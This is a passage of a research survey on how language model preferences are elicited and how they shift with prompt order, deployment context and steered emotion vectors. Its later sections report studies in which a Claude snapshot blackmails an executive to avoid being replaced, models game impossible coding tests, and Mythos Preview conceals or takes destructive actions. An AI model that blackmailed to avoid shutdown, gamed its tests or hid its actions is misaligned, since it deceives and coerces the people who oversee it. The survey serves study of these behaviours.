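The order of the options should never affect which one a model chooses. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. For most models, the split was far from even. Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put almost all the probability on one label, while Llama 3.1 8B, the closest to even, split it about 58 to 42.

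Most studies ask in both orders and average the answers, which removes the bias towards one label but distorts the measured strength of the preference. Suppose that a model's log odds favour x over y by 1 for its content and favour whichever option is labelled "A" by 3. If the first option is labelled "A", the model picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which implies log odds of only 0.2. Pooling hot and cold choices without recording the cue is the same mistake. Buchanan and Foster avoid it by calculating the log odds of choosing "A" separately for each order and taking half the difference, which gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

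An average can also make a strong position bias look like indifference. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model picked the larger one about half the time because it was following the position of the options. With no deadline, its preference was stable when the options changed places, so stability under one prompt did not guarantee stability under another. Several frontier models chose sensibly at least 95% of the time.

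An analyst can easily justify discarding the effect of an option's position, because everyone accepts the normative assumption that an outcome isn't worth more for being listed first. The effects of deployment context are harder to dismiss.

### The same question inside a task

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes and five models: two versions of Llama, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the top of the prompt, they told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. After the options, they told it to reason within that task before choosing. A neutral prompt had no task. This experiment and a similar study of countries produced more than 1.2 million choices in total.

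The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The two figures are compatible because a rank correlation gives most weight to large moves. For a list of n outcomes, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the number of places that each outcome moves. With 50 outcomes, ρ stays at 0.96 even if every outcome moves by about four places. That is enough to reverse many comparisons between neighbours, such as deaths in two regions of the world.

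The 60.8% is a generous count because each outcome could shift between any of ten pairs of contexts. Significant shifts occurred in 21.9% of the individual comparisons, each of which covered one outcome and one pair of contexts. World events such as nuclear war shifted least often, at 7%, compared with 24% for human lives and 34% for animals. Mazeika and colleagues drew some of their most worrying conclusions from comparisons involving human lives and the model's own survival, where the fine-grained ordering is less stable.

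Exchange rates between outcomes moved more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's score by another's, which gives statements like "this model would trade so much money for a life". For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio among the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For a life measured against a large sum of money, it was 1.89 times the lowest. These figures compare only the two most extreme contexts, and they depend on where "no change" falls. If two outcomes score 2 and 1, their ratio is 2. If a new context raises "no change" by half a unit and leaves the gap between the outcomes the same, they score 1.5 and 0.5, and the ratio is 3. An exchange rate can therefore move substantially without any change in how the two outcomes compare with each other. But anyone who quotes such a rate as a fixed property of a model is relying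 on this zero point.

The shifts in preference are too frequent for random variation to explain. In the country study, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the deployment context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 5%. These controls cover only one model and the country questions, so they don't show how much noise to expect in the exchange rates.

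The same study shows why a neutral prompt is a poor baseline. Compared with its average across contexts, every model ranked countries of the Global North higher under the neutral prompt and countries of the Global South higher when writing a vlog. Kerche and colleagues had earlier concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North, but they used bare questions, which sample its rankings near the end of the range that most favours the North.

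Trhlik and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most context-sensitive of the five models and Llama-3.1-8B the least, because 33% of Claude's shifts in rank were statistically significant, compared with 12% of Llama's. But the average outcome moved about as far in both models, 2.6 places in Claude and 2.7 in Llama. Claude's answers were probably less noisy, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. Claude's exchange rates did vary more, by a median factor of 3.68 compared with 1.69 for Llama's.

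### What P* would keep and drop

P* ranks one option above another only if the agent never chooses the second when the first is available. If we apply it with the deployment context as an ancillary condition, the comparisons most likely to remain are between very different outcomes, such as averting a death and owing money. Many comparisons within a category would be lost. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's fitted rankings, the school essay and the neutral prompt disagreed for six of the seven regions on whether preventing an AI from modifying itself ranks above averting one death, so those six comparisons would also be lost. The vlog script also put preventing self-modification first for two regions, so the seventh comparison would remain only if its region was not one of those two.

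The word "never" is a problem, however, because P* drops a comparison if the model picks y over x even once. Trhlik and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times in each context, or 100 times in all. A model that picks y over x 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers, and is virtually certain to do so in 1,000. Asking more times would therefore leave fewer comparisons, and eventually none. As Buchanan and Foster point out, the usual rule for turning a language model's internal scores into output gives every possible token a probability above zero, so in principle the "never" condition cannot be met.

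A threshold solves this. We could rank x above y if, in every context, the probability that the model picks y from the two is at most ε, with ε set to 10%, say. If the Thurstonian formula holds within each context, the resulting ranking is transitive for any ε below one half. To see why, write s(x, y) for √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) and let k be the number for which Φ(k) = 1 − ε. If x passes the test against y, and y against z, then

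μ(x) − μ(z) ≥ k[s(x, y) + s(y, z)] ≥ k s(x, z),

so x passes against z. Raw answers to pairwise questions offer no such guarantee and could still form a cycle.

At least 29 identical answers per context are needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate of other answers is below a 10% threshold. Twenty can exclude only rates above about 14%. The result also depends on the sampling temperature. A model whose log odds favour x over y by 2 picks y 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, which fails the test, and 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, which passes. Using a threshold also adds a normative assumption, that rare answers are slips. This seems reasonable when the rare answers are scattered at random, but less so if they all come from one wording of the question.

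P* also calls for choices from larger sets, where language models are least consistent. Buchanan and Foster tested six conditions that a stable utility function should satisfy, using internal scores for open-weight models and repeated answers for the others. All twelve models chose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 on transitivity, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857. Apart from the position bias, the weakest results came from adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two. Luce's choice axiom implies that this should not change the odds between those two, but scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

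Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. This fits what Trhlik and colleagues found with contexts. The index may explain part of the difference between models. Gemma 4 reacts most strongly to differences in value and Llama 3.1 8B most weakly, and a model whose odds are always close to even has little room to shift them.

A more basic doubt about applying P* here is whether the context belongs to the circumstances or to the option. Bernheim and Rangel treat a feature as part of the option if it stays the same when someone else makes the decision. If the model is choosing between two states of the world, the essay it is writing is part of the circumstances. But the model may instead be choosing which outcome a school essay should favour. A school essay that favours A is the same whoever writes it, so in that case the context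 is part of the option, and rankings from different contexts don't conflict.

### Principles, purposes and who is asking

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested whether language models endorse a principle in general and then depart from it in particular cases, as people often do. They asked 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and compared the answers with forced choices in specific scenarios. A model that favoured a principle in nine of the ten paraphrases but in only half of the scenarios would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

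Some of these departures only appear inconsistent. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two people. A strict utilitarian would swerve both times, but the general question was about sacrificing only one life, so the model's answer did not commit it to sacrificing two.

In a more troubling example, GPT-4.1 played an attractive man called Peter and chose a very attractive partner over a richer one of average looks. When it played Kate, who had the same looks and income, it made the opposite choice. Asked to explain, it cited compatibility and stability but did not mention the switch from a man to a woman, which was the only change. A researcher who relied on that explanation would have missed the cause of the choice.

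Gu and colleagues also compare the models by KL divergence. GPT-4.1 scored much higher than Gemini, and they infer that GPT-4.1's internal reasoning is more sensitive to context. The inference is weak because they calculate the divergence from the same answers. A fall from 99% to 62% gives a divergence of 1.09, and a fall from 70% to 33% gives 0.29, although both are 37 points. A high score may only mean that the model's general answers were close to unanimous. They left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it took a neutral position on 84% of the general questions, although it chose in the specific scenarios.

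Other experiments vary the purpose of a choice or the person asking. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and an ordinary one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, raising the rate by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%. The gift card is the better example of a cue because it is almost no evidence of what the buyer wants, whereas calling the purchase a special treat is close to requesting the premium product.

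According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar effect, with the model's pairwise preferences shifting substantially depending on who asked and how. The evidence comes from one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare, but it points to a source of variation that the five writing tasks did not isolate.

### Offering a model what it prefers

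If a model's elicited ranking of outcomes is like a person's preferences, it should affect more than the model's answers to questions about the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by telling each model that it was writing for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcome.

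Across 8,400 pairs, texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to check that the judges could detect better work and the models could produce it.

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate for the changed prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
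| Prize from the top third of the model's ranking | Prize from the bottom third | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to do well because the competition matters | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Prize that funds something harmful | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea improved the models' work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were not already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility did not improve the work, and letting the models reason before they wrote an essay made no difference. The models did no better work when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with no stated prize. The interval allows for a small effect, but one much smaller than the effect of the plea.

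It is less clear what the plea shows about motivation. A plea contains information about what the user wants, and a system trained to follow instructions will respond to that whether or not it cares about anything. A conscientious translator might also work equally hard whichever charity her client supports, and harder when the client says the job is important, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she had no opinion about charities.

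However, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the texts written for harmful prizes were worse than those written for no prize. So the consequences of winning can affect the quality of the work, at least when they are of a kind that developers probably trained the models to avoid. The sponsor's prizes in the main comparison were often good in themselves, such as saving people or pandas, and a model might respond to whether a prize is harmful without responding to how good it is.

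Elicited rankings may carry over better to tasks where the model again has to choose. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found donation advice and refusal patterns in line with models' preferences, but mixed or null effects on how well the models performed tasks. Recommending a charity is closer to choosing between two outcomes than writing a better essay is. This limits how reassuring the result on effort can be, because a model that ranks some nationalities above others might translate equally well for all of them and still allocate aid unfairly.

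Preferences inferred from a language model's choices in one setting are an imperfect guide to its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to a model's answers to elicitation questions and uses them to predict its moves in games. It looks only at the final round, when there is no future to plan for, so a difference in foresight cannot explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were most consistently off for the money the model itself would receive. For the other player's money and for environmental outcomes, the size of the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

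### Letting a model choose where to go

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they did. Each model first answered open questions about what it would most like to discuss. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 mostly brought up consciousness and understanding. Each model then entered a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to answer. One room's letters covered the model's favourite topics, and the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model, respectively. After visiting all four, the model could go where it liked.

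In a second condition, after four letters, entry began to cost 20 coins for the rooms with the favourite topics and 2 for the room with the criticism. In a third, entry instead earned 2 coins for the favourite topics and 20 for the criticism. Each model had ten sessions per condition.

| Model | Free choice: favourite topics / criticism | Entry fees: favourite topics / criticism | Payments: favourite topics / criticism |
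|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

(The figures are average letters read per session. The first one for Sonnet 3.7 follows from its 26% share of the letters.)

When the choice was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 chose as their answers predicted, while Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference. Opus 4's favourite room remained its top choice even when another room paid ten times as much. This is better evidence of a stable preference than answers alone, and it fits the idea that rankings carry over when the model has options to choose from.

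However, the coins are a weak test of how strong the preference is. The models started the fee condition with 200 coins and had nothing else to spend them on. One fee also covered as many letters as the model chose to read. Tagliabue and Dung note that they never gave the models a reason to save or spend. In the payment condition, Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room full of criticism, collecting 1,150 coins on average, even though the coins bought nothing. It may have treated collecting coins as the goal of the exercise.

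Tagliabue and Dung argue that if several independent measures of welfare agree, the most likely explanation is that they measure the same thing. But the measures may not be independent. Asking the model what it would discuss with complete freedom and letting it explore a building freely both invite it to write as an AI with interests of its own. If training gave the model a habit of turning to the topic of consciousness in such situations, the two measures would agree whether or not the habit reflects anything good for the model.

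Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess autonomy, purpose and other aspects of well-being in people. They varied details that should not matter, for example by asking for a flower symbol after every word. These changes generally altered the scores, although some specific patterns were consistent. Most other models could not be included because they refused to answer 80% to 100% of such questions. Tagliabue and Dung attribute the refusals to training, and add that a model trained to say it suffers would be no more trustworthy than one trained to deny it. They remain uncertain whether their methods measure welfare.

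### A new preference, a new guess or no motive

A deployment context may change a model's answers by changing its preferences or by changing its prediction of what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, in which each context brings out values from different training text. They point out that models from three countries shifted in the same direction.

The common direction supports the second explanation equally well, because shared training text would also give the models similar ideas of what a Reddit post usually says. A ghostwriter who drafts a sermon and then a comedy routine will favour different things in each without changing her values. The prompts told the models to reason within the task, which is close to giving a ghostwriter a commission. The large effect of "a special treat" is also consistent with the models guessing what the user wanted. In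 *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, however, prompts that effectively told the model to think like someone shopping for pleasure had only a moderate effect. This fits the second explanation less well, because a model that was simply doing what the user wanted should have responded to those prompts most.

We can ask the ghostwriter what she thinks when she is off duty. The closest equivalent for a language model is asking it a question with nothing added to the prompt, and Trhlik and colleagues found that the answers have a style and slant of their own.

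Researchers could borrow a test from the experiments on smokers, in which the effect of a picture disappeared once people learned that it did not indicate which key would be rewarded. They could keep the school essay in the prompt but state that the choice will not appear in the essay, that no teacher will see it, and that the outcome will really happen. If the ranking then matched the one obtained with the news article, the model had been using the essay as information about what to write. If the ranking did not change, it would be more plausible that the essay had changed the model's preferences. However, the model might not believe the statement, and there is no obvious way to make the statement true.

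The remaining possibility is that the rankings motivate nothing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that elicitation does not find the kind of desires that motivate people and animals, and suggest that the feelings that accompany such desires may be absent too. Their results make a good case that these scores do not act as incentives for written work. The argument about feelings is much weaker, because it assumes that preference, effort and feeling go together in a language model as they do in people. A lack of motivation is also compatible with the other explanations. A ranking can follow the model's guess about the user, change from one task to the next, and have no influence on how hard the model works. It may still decide which option the model picks when given a choice, and in a system that allocates money or medical care, those choices are what people would most need to predict.

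## Experiments that change a model's internal states

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can measure the state that a text produces, or induce a state without changing the text around the model's choices. All the agents in this section are language models.

Such states can provide the kind of evidence that Bernheim and Rangel look for before discarding a choice. Suppose a model picks A in one context and B in another, and an identifiable internal state accompanies B. If researchers can change the choice between A and B by switching that state on and off, they have good reason to say that the state triggers the choice of B, but they need a further argument to call that choice a mistake.

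### Finding an emotion inside a model

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in this space that correspond to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

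1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word (12 on each of 100 topics) in which a character experiences that emotion.
3. They fed the stories back to the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, to leave what was distinctive about each one.
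5. They removed the main directions in which activations vary when the text is emotionally neutral.

The result is one "emotion vector" for each word. A text activates a vector to the extent that the model's activations point the same way. To steer the model, researchers add the vector to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αN v/|v|

Here h is the original activation, v is the emotion vector, N is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the steering strength.

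The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The model also seems to prepare an emotional tone before it replies. Activation at the last token before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with activation during the reply. For activation at the end of the user's message, the correlation was 0.59.

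### Steering a preference

Changing the tone of a model's writing is fairly easy. In *Negative Before Positive* (2026), subtracting a "good news" direction from the activations of three small models shifted 70% to 84% of emotionally neutral prompts towards negative (unpleasant) valence. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether steering also changes choices.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the activities in every possible pair, in both orders (4,032 questions), and converted its answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and the fraud 583. In separate prompts, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded which vectors were active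 as it read the description. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with an activity's Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

The model's knowledge of which activities people find pleasant could alone explain these correlations. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the choices while steering the model on the tokens that described only half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering closely matched the original correlation (r = 0.85).

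On the usual Elo scale, if an activity and its rival start with equal scores and the rival's score stays the same, gaining 212 points raises the activity's chance of being preferred from 50% to 77%, and losing 303 points lowers it to 15%. Shifts of this size are large enough to reverse many close comparisons, but too small to make formatting tables more attractive than being trusted, which scores over a thousand points higher.

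The result is good evidence that these representations influence the model's stated preferences. But the steering acted on the description of one option, whereas a craving affects the person who is choosing. Adding the bliss representation while the model processes the description of data entry may simply make it represent data entry as a nicer activity. In the earlier equation for the smokers, this looks more like a change in u, the value of an option, than a push towards one answer regardless of its value.

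The link between pleasantness and preference may also be weaker in other models. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) draws on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports how emotion vectors respond to tasks that models prefer. Across the models in that analysis, preference correlated with arousal (an emotion's intensity) at 0.35 to 0.43 and with valence (its pleasantness) at −0.14 to 0.22.

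### Blackmail and impossible tests

The same team also tested whether emotion vectors affect misconduct. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a scenario in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does.

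The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again when it considered how little time Alex had left and decided on blackmail. It subsided when the model went back to ordinary emails. Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the blackmail rates as 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and 0% when they did the reverse.

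Other emotions had less straightforward effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail.

In the second test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any correct method could. It could pass the tests by exploiting an unusual property of the test lists. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

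Suppressing "calm" produced outbursts in the model's text, including "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. In those cases, an observer reading only the text would have seen no sign of the state behind the cheating.

### Pressure and induced emotion in other models

Most users can affect a model's state only through what they write. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four impossible coding tasks and followed its first attempt with one of eight messages, with 20 runs per message. Usman searched the final answers for text that suggests a shortcut, such as "hardcod", and text that admits the problem, such as "impossible". He also measured how far the activations at the end of each answer were from those in the calm condition.

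| Follow-up message | Runs with shortcut wording | Runs with honest wording | Distance from calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 6 | 34.8 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 4 | 24.6 |
| Shame | 0 | 2 | 24.3 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 27.8 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 41.0 |
| Pressure | 11 | 0 | 24.1 |

Emotion is probably not the main cause of the large difference between the pressure and calm results. The pressure message told the model that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", while the calm message asked for the most truthful answer. A model that follows instructions would behave differently in the two cases without any change of state. The urgency message did not permit a shortcut, and shortcut wording appeared in 3 of its 20 runs, too few to distinguish from 0 of 20 under calm, while the shame message produced no shortcut wording.

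The activations do not predict the behaviour either, since pressure changed them least but had the largest effect on behaviour. Usman also steered two models in a pilot with four forced-choice questions. In a model with 2 billion parameters, adding the pressure direction raised the probability of the shortcut from 52% to 59%, and adding the calm direction lowered it to 45%. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, both effects were reversed, with pressure lowering the probability from 16% to 12% and calm raising it to 27%.

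Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, asked each model to imagine a scene meant to arouse an emotion, without naming the emotion or giving instructions about the task. The model then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties that make them lose money in the long run. The other two pay $50 a card and make a profit. Mood affects how quickly people come to favour the profitable decks, but induced emotion had no significant effect on the models on average.

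Anger did change how some of the models played early on. In a simple set-up that gave it only the record of past draws, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds sooner when angry (p = 0.0003). GPT-oss-20b settled later when angry in the same set-up. Neither change consistently led to better or worse choices in the next stage of the game. With four models, three set-ups and several measures, one would expect a few significant differences by chance, though a p-value as low as 0.0003 is hard to attribute to chance.

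A user's emotions seem to affect a model's answers even less when the question has a right answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed little. On school mathematics problems, no emotion changed the accuracy of any of four models by more than 1.8 percentage points, while adding an emotion and also paraphrasing the question lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently raised or lowered accuracy.

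These null results are reassuring about arithmetic but provide little evidence about objectives. Hunger can change what a shopper buys without affecting her ability to add up the bill. Cues should have the most effect when the model has to weigh one outcome against another, as in the blackmail scenario, and most of Zhao and colleagues' questions don't require this.

Direct steering has larger effects. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10. On a test of harmful requests, a valence of −3 reduced the probability of unsafe output by 52.7% compared with the neutral setting. The best setting varied by task, as stories were most creative at a valence of +3, while an agent planning and carrying out several steps succeeded most often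 at −3. Most of the relationships were curved, with performance dropping at the extremes. The model was safer at high dominance partly because it often gave a generic refusal.

### Does the state outlast the steering?

Emotion vectors mostly encode whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, whereas a craving can last for an evening. When Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors encode the character's fear, and when the story ends they may go back to encoding emotions relevant to Claude's own part in the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state encoded as persistent activity. An active "desperate" vector therefore does not establish that the desperation belongs to the agent making the choice.

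The model can still use what it computed earlier. When users described an anniversary party in identical sentences, the later layers represented the party as less happy if the user had first written that the marriage had been going badly than if it had been going well.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether such a trace can affect a later choice. They built a single vector from the difference between passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and passages about unpleasant ones, such as distress and dread. They then had seven open-weight models write about two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", visiting each six times. They steered each model only during its visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

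The more positive the steering, the more likely the model was to choose the steered zone. This could have happened because the steered passages were more cheerful and the model could still read them. In a second experiment, Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write every passage without steering. They ran the finished text through the model again, and steered it only on the parts about one zone. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, in what engineers call a key-value cache, and uses them when it processes later text. By the time of the choice the words were the same in every condition, and only the stored results differed. The measure was

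Δm = (log p_S − log p_U) with steering − (log p_S − log p_U) without,

where p_S and p_U are the probabilities of choosing the steered and unsteered zones. The effect grew with the dose of steering, and it was robust in five of the seven models. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were the exceptions.

A state can affect a choice made after the state has ended, without leaving any sign in the text. What remains seems to be an evaluation of the zone rather than a mood. When Berg and Kaiser asked the model which zone a third person who had been to neither would choose, the steering affected its prediction just as much. This lasting evaluation has more in common with the learned forecasts of reward that Bernheim and Rangel describe in addiction than with hot mode, in which the person is still under the cue's influence when choosing.

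Berg and Kaiser also let one model, OLMo-2-32B, control its own steering. It regularly removed a negative state, more often at higher doses and significantly more often than it removed steering in random directions, but it did not tend to give itself the positive state. This behaviour is closer to relieving a discomfort, or to imitating people who do, than to an addict's avoidance of cues. An addict who checks into a clinic is guarding against a bad choice he expects to make, and the model had no such choice ahead of it.

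### How close this comes to hot mode

The blackmail results resemble Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode in several ways. Ordinary events in the task, such as a deadline, activate the "desperate" vector without steering. Steering shows that the vector affects the outcome. If Goldenberg and Gross's figures are right, the blackmail rate rises from 22% of runs to 72%, making blackmail the more common response.

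The average blackmail rates, 22% without steering and 72% with it, are not enough to determine how the state acts. Steering might put the model into a hot mode in 64% of runs, in which it always resorts to blackmail, and leave the other runs unaffected (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.22 ≈ 0.72). Or it might raise the log odds of blackmail by 2.2 in every run. Results for individual scenarios could distinguish these possibilities. In a scenario where the unsteered model resorts to blackmail 1% of the time, a hot mode would raise the rate to about 64%, but a uniform increase in log odds would raise it only to about 8%.

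Steering may also produce internal states that no text would produce. In the preference test, Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector half as long as the average activation, at several layers. If the vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, this turns the activation by about 27 degrees. The effect reversed at high levels of "anger", so a strong dose can do something different from a weak one. Comparing steering with cues therefore requires doses within the range that real situations produce.

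Even natural triggers differ from the economists' cues, which don't change the consequences of each option. A model that has failed a test repeatedly, or has seven minutes left, has learned something about its options. Peiris argues that the vectors may track situations of this kind, such as an agent running out of options, and correlate with emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional language. In the Mythos Preview system card, steering with "paranoia" or "perfectionist" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a character trait, but both would suit a situation that calls for care.

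Peiris also argues that a model driven by desperation should sound desperate. This is less convincing, since people can act out of desperation and still write calmly. Peiris's better test is to apply the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. The system card reports only other internal measurements for these episodes. If the emotion vectors' activations stay flat while the representations of concealment are active, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most serious misconduct.

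If Peiris is right, steering with "desperate" gives the model a false impression that it has no other way out. Bernheim and Rangel's rule on misperceived options would count a choice made under that impression as a mistake. But on the same reading, a desperate state that arises without steering would be an accurate response to a bad situation, and the rule would give no reason to discard the choices that follow from it.

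Goldenberg and Gross object to calling these states emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They see no comparable reorganisation in Claude, only a learned representation of emotional concepts that affects its output like any other feature of the context. This is a reasonable objection to the word "emotion", but a state could lack such reorganisation and still resemble hot mode, which Bernheim and Rangel define by its effect on choice.

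None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the "functional emotions" they describe do not imply subjective experience, and Berg and Kaiser say it is unclear whether any experience accompanies the traces they found.

### Is the calm state the one to trust?

In the economists' model, cold mode is what remains when no cue is acting. Researchers, however, produced both the calm model and the desperate model by adding a vector, so the calm model is no more the real one than the desperate model is. The unsteered snapshot was neither, and it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. The unsteered state is not neutral either. According to Anthropic, the later stages of training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and less "enthusiastic", so its ordinary state partly results from the developers' decisions.

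Choosing the state that leads to the best behaviour is a sensible way to decide how a system should run, but it relies on people's view of good behaviour and does not show which of the model's choices express its objective. It also favours different states in different tests. Calm led to good behaviour in the blackmail and coding tests, but nervousness also reduced blackmail, mildly negative valence made Qwen3-8B safer, and Peiris reports that positive emotion vectors made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions.

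Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires evidence that the steered models failed to take in the facts, and there is little. A model that writes "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" has evidently noticed that the shortcut is a cheat. The model steered with strong "anger" is a better candidate, because once it had exposed the affair it could no longer use the threat of exposure, which might have prevented its replacement. But this was a mistake only if the model was trying to prevent the replacement.

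Researchers could look for such failures directly. While a model is under "desperate" steering, they could ask it whether its shortcut would work on other lists of numbers, whether a correct solution exists, and what the user would think of the code. If it answered worse than the unsteered model, they would have a reason to discount its choice even if they had no preference for the calm model's behaviour. If it answered correctly and cheated anyway, it would be more like the addict who rushed out to find heroin knowing that it would be disastrous. But the addict rejected what he was doing, and the model may have no view of its own opposing the choice.

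## Recovering training objectives from model outputs

An auditor who cannot measure or steer a language model's activations can still try to infer what its training rewarded by examining the text it writes. Researchers have recently applied IRL to this problem. They train a model on a known reward, withhold that reward from the inference method, and check how much of it the method recovers from the model's text.

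### Outputs as demonstrations

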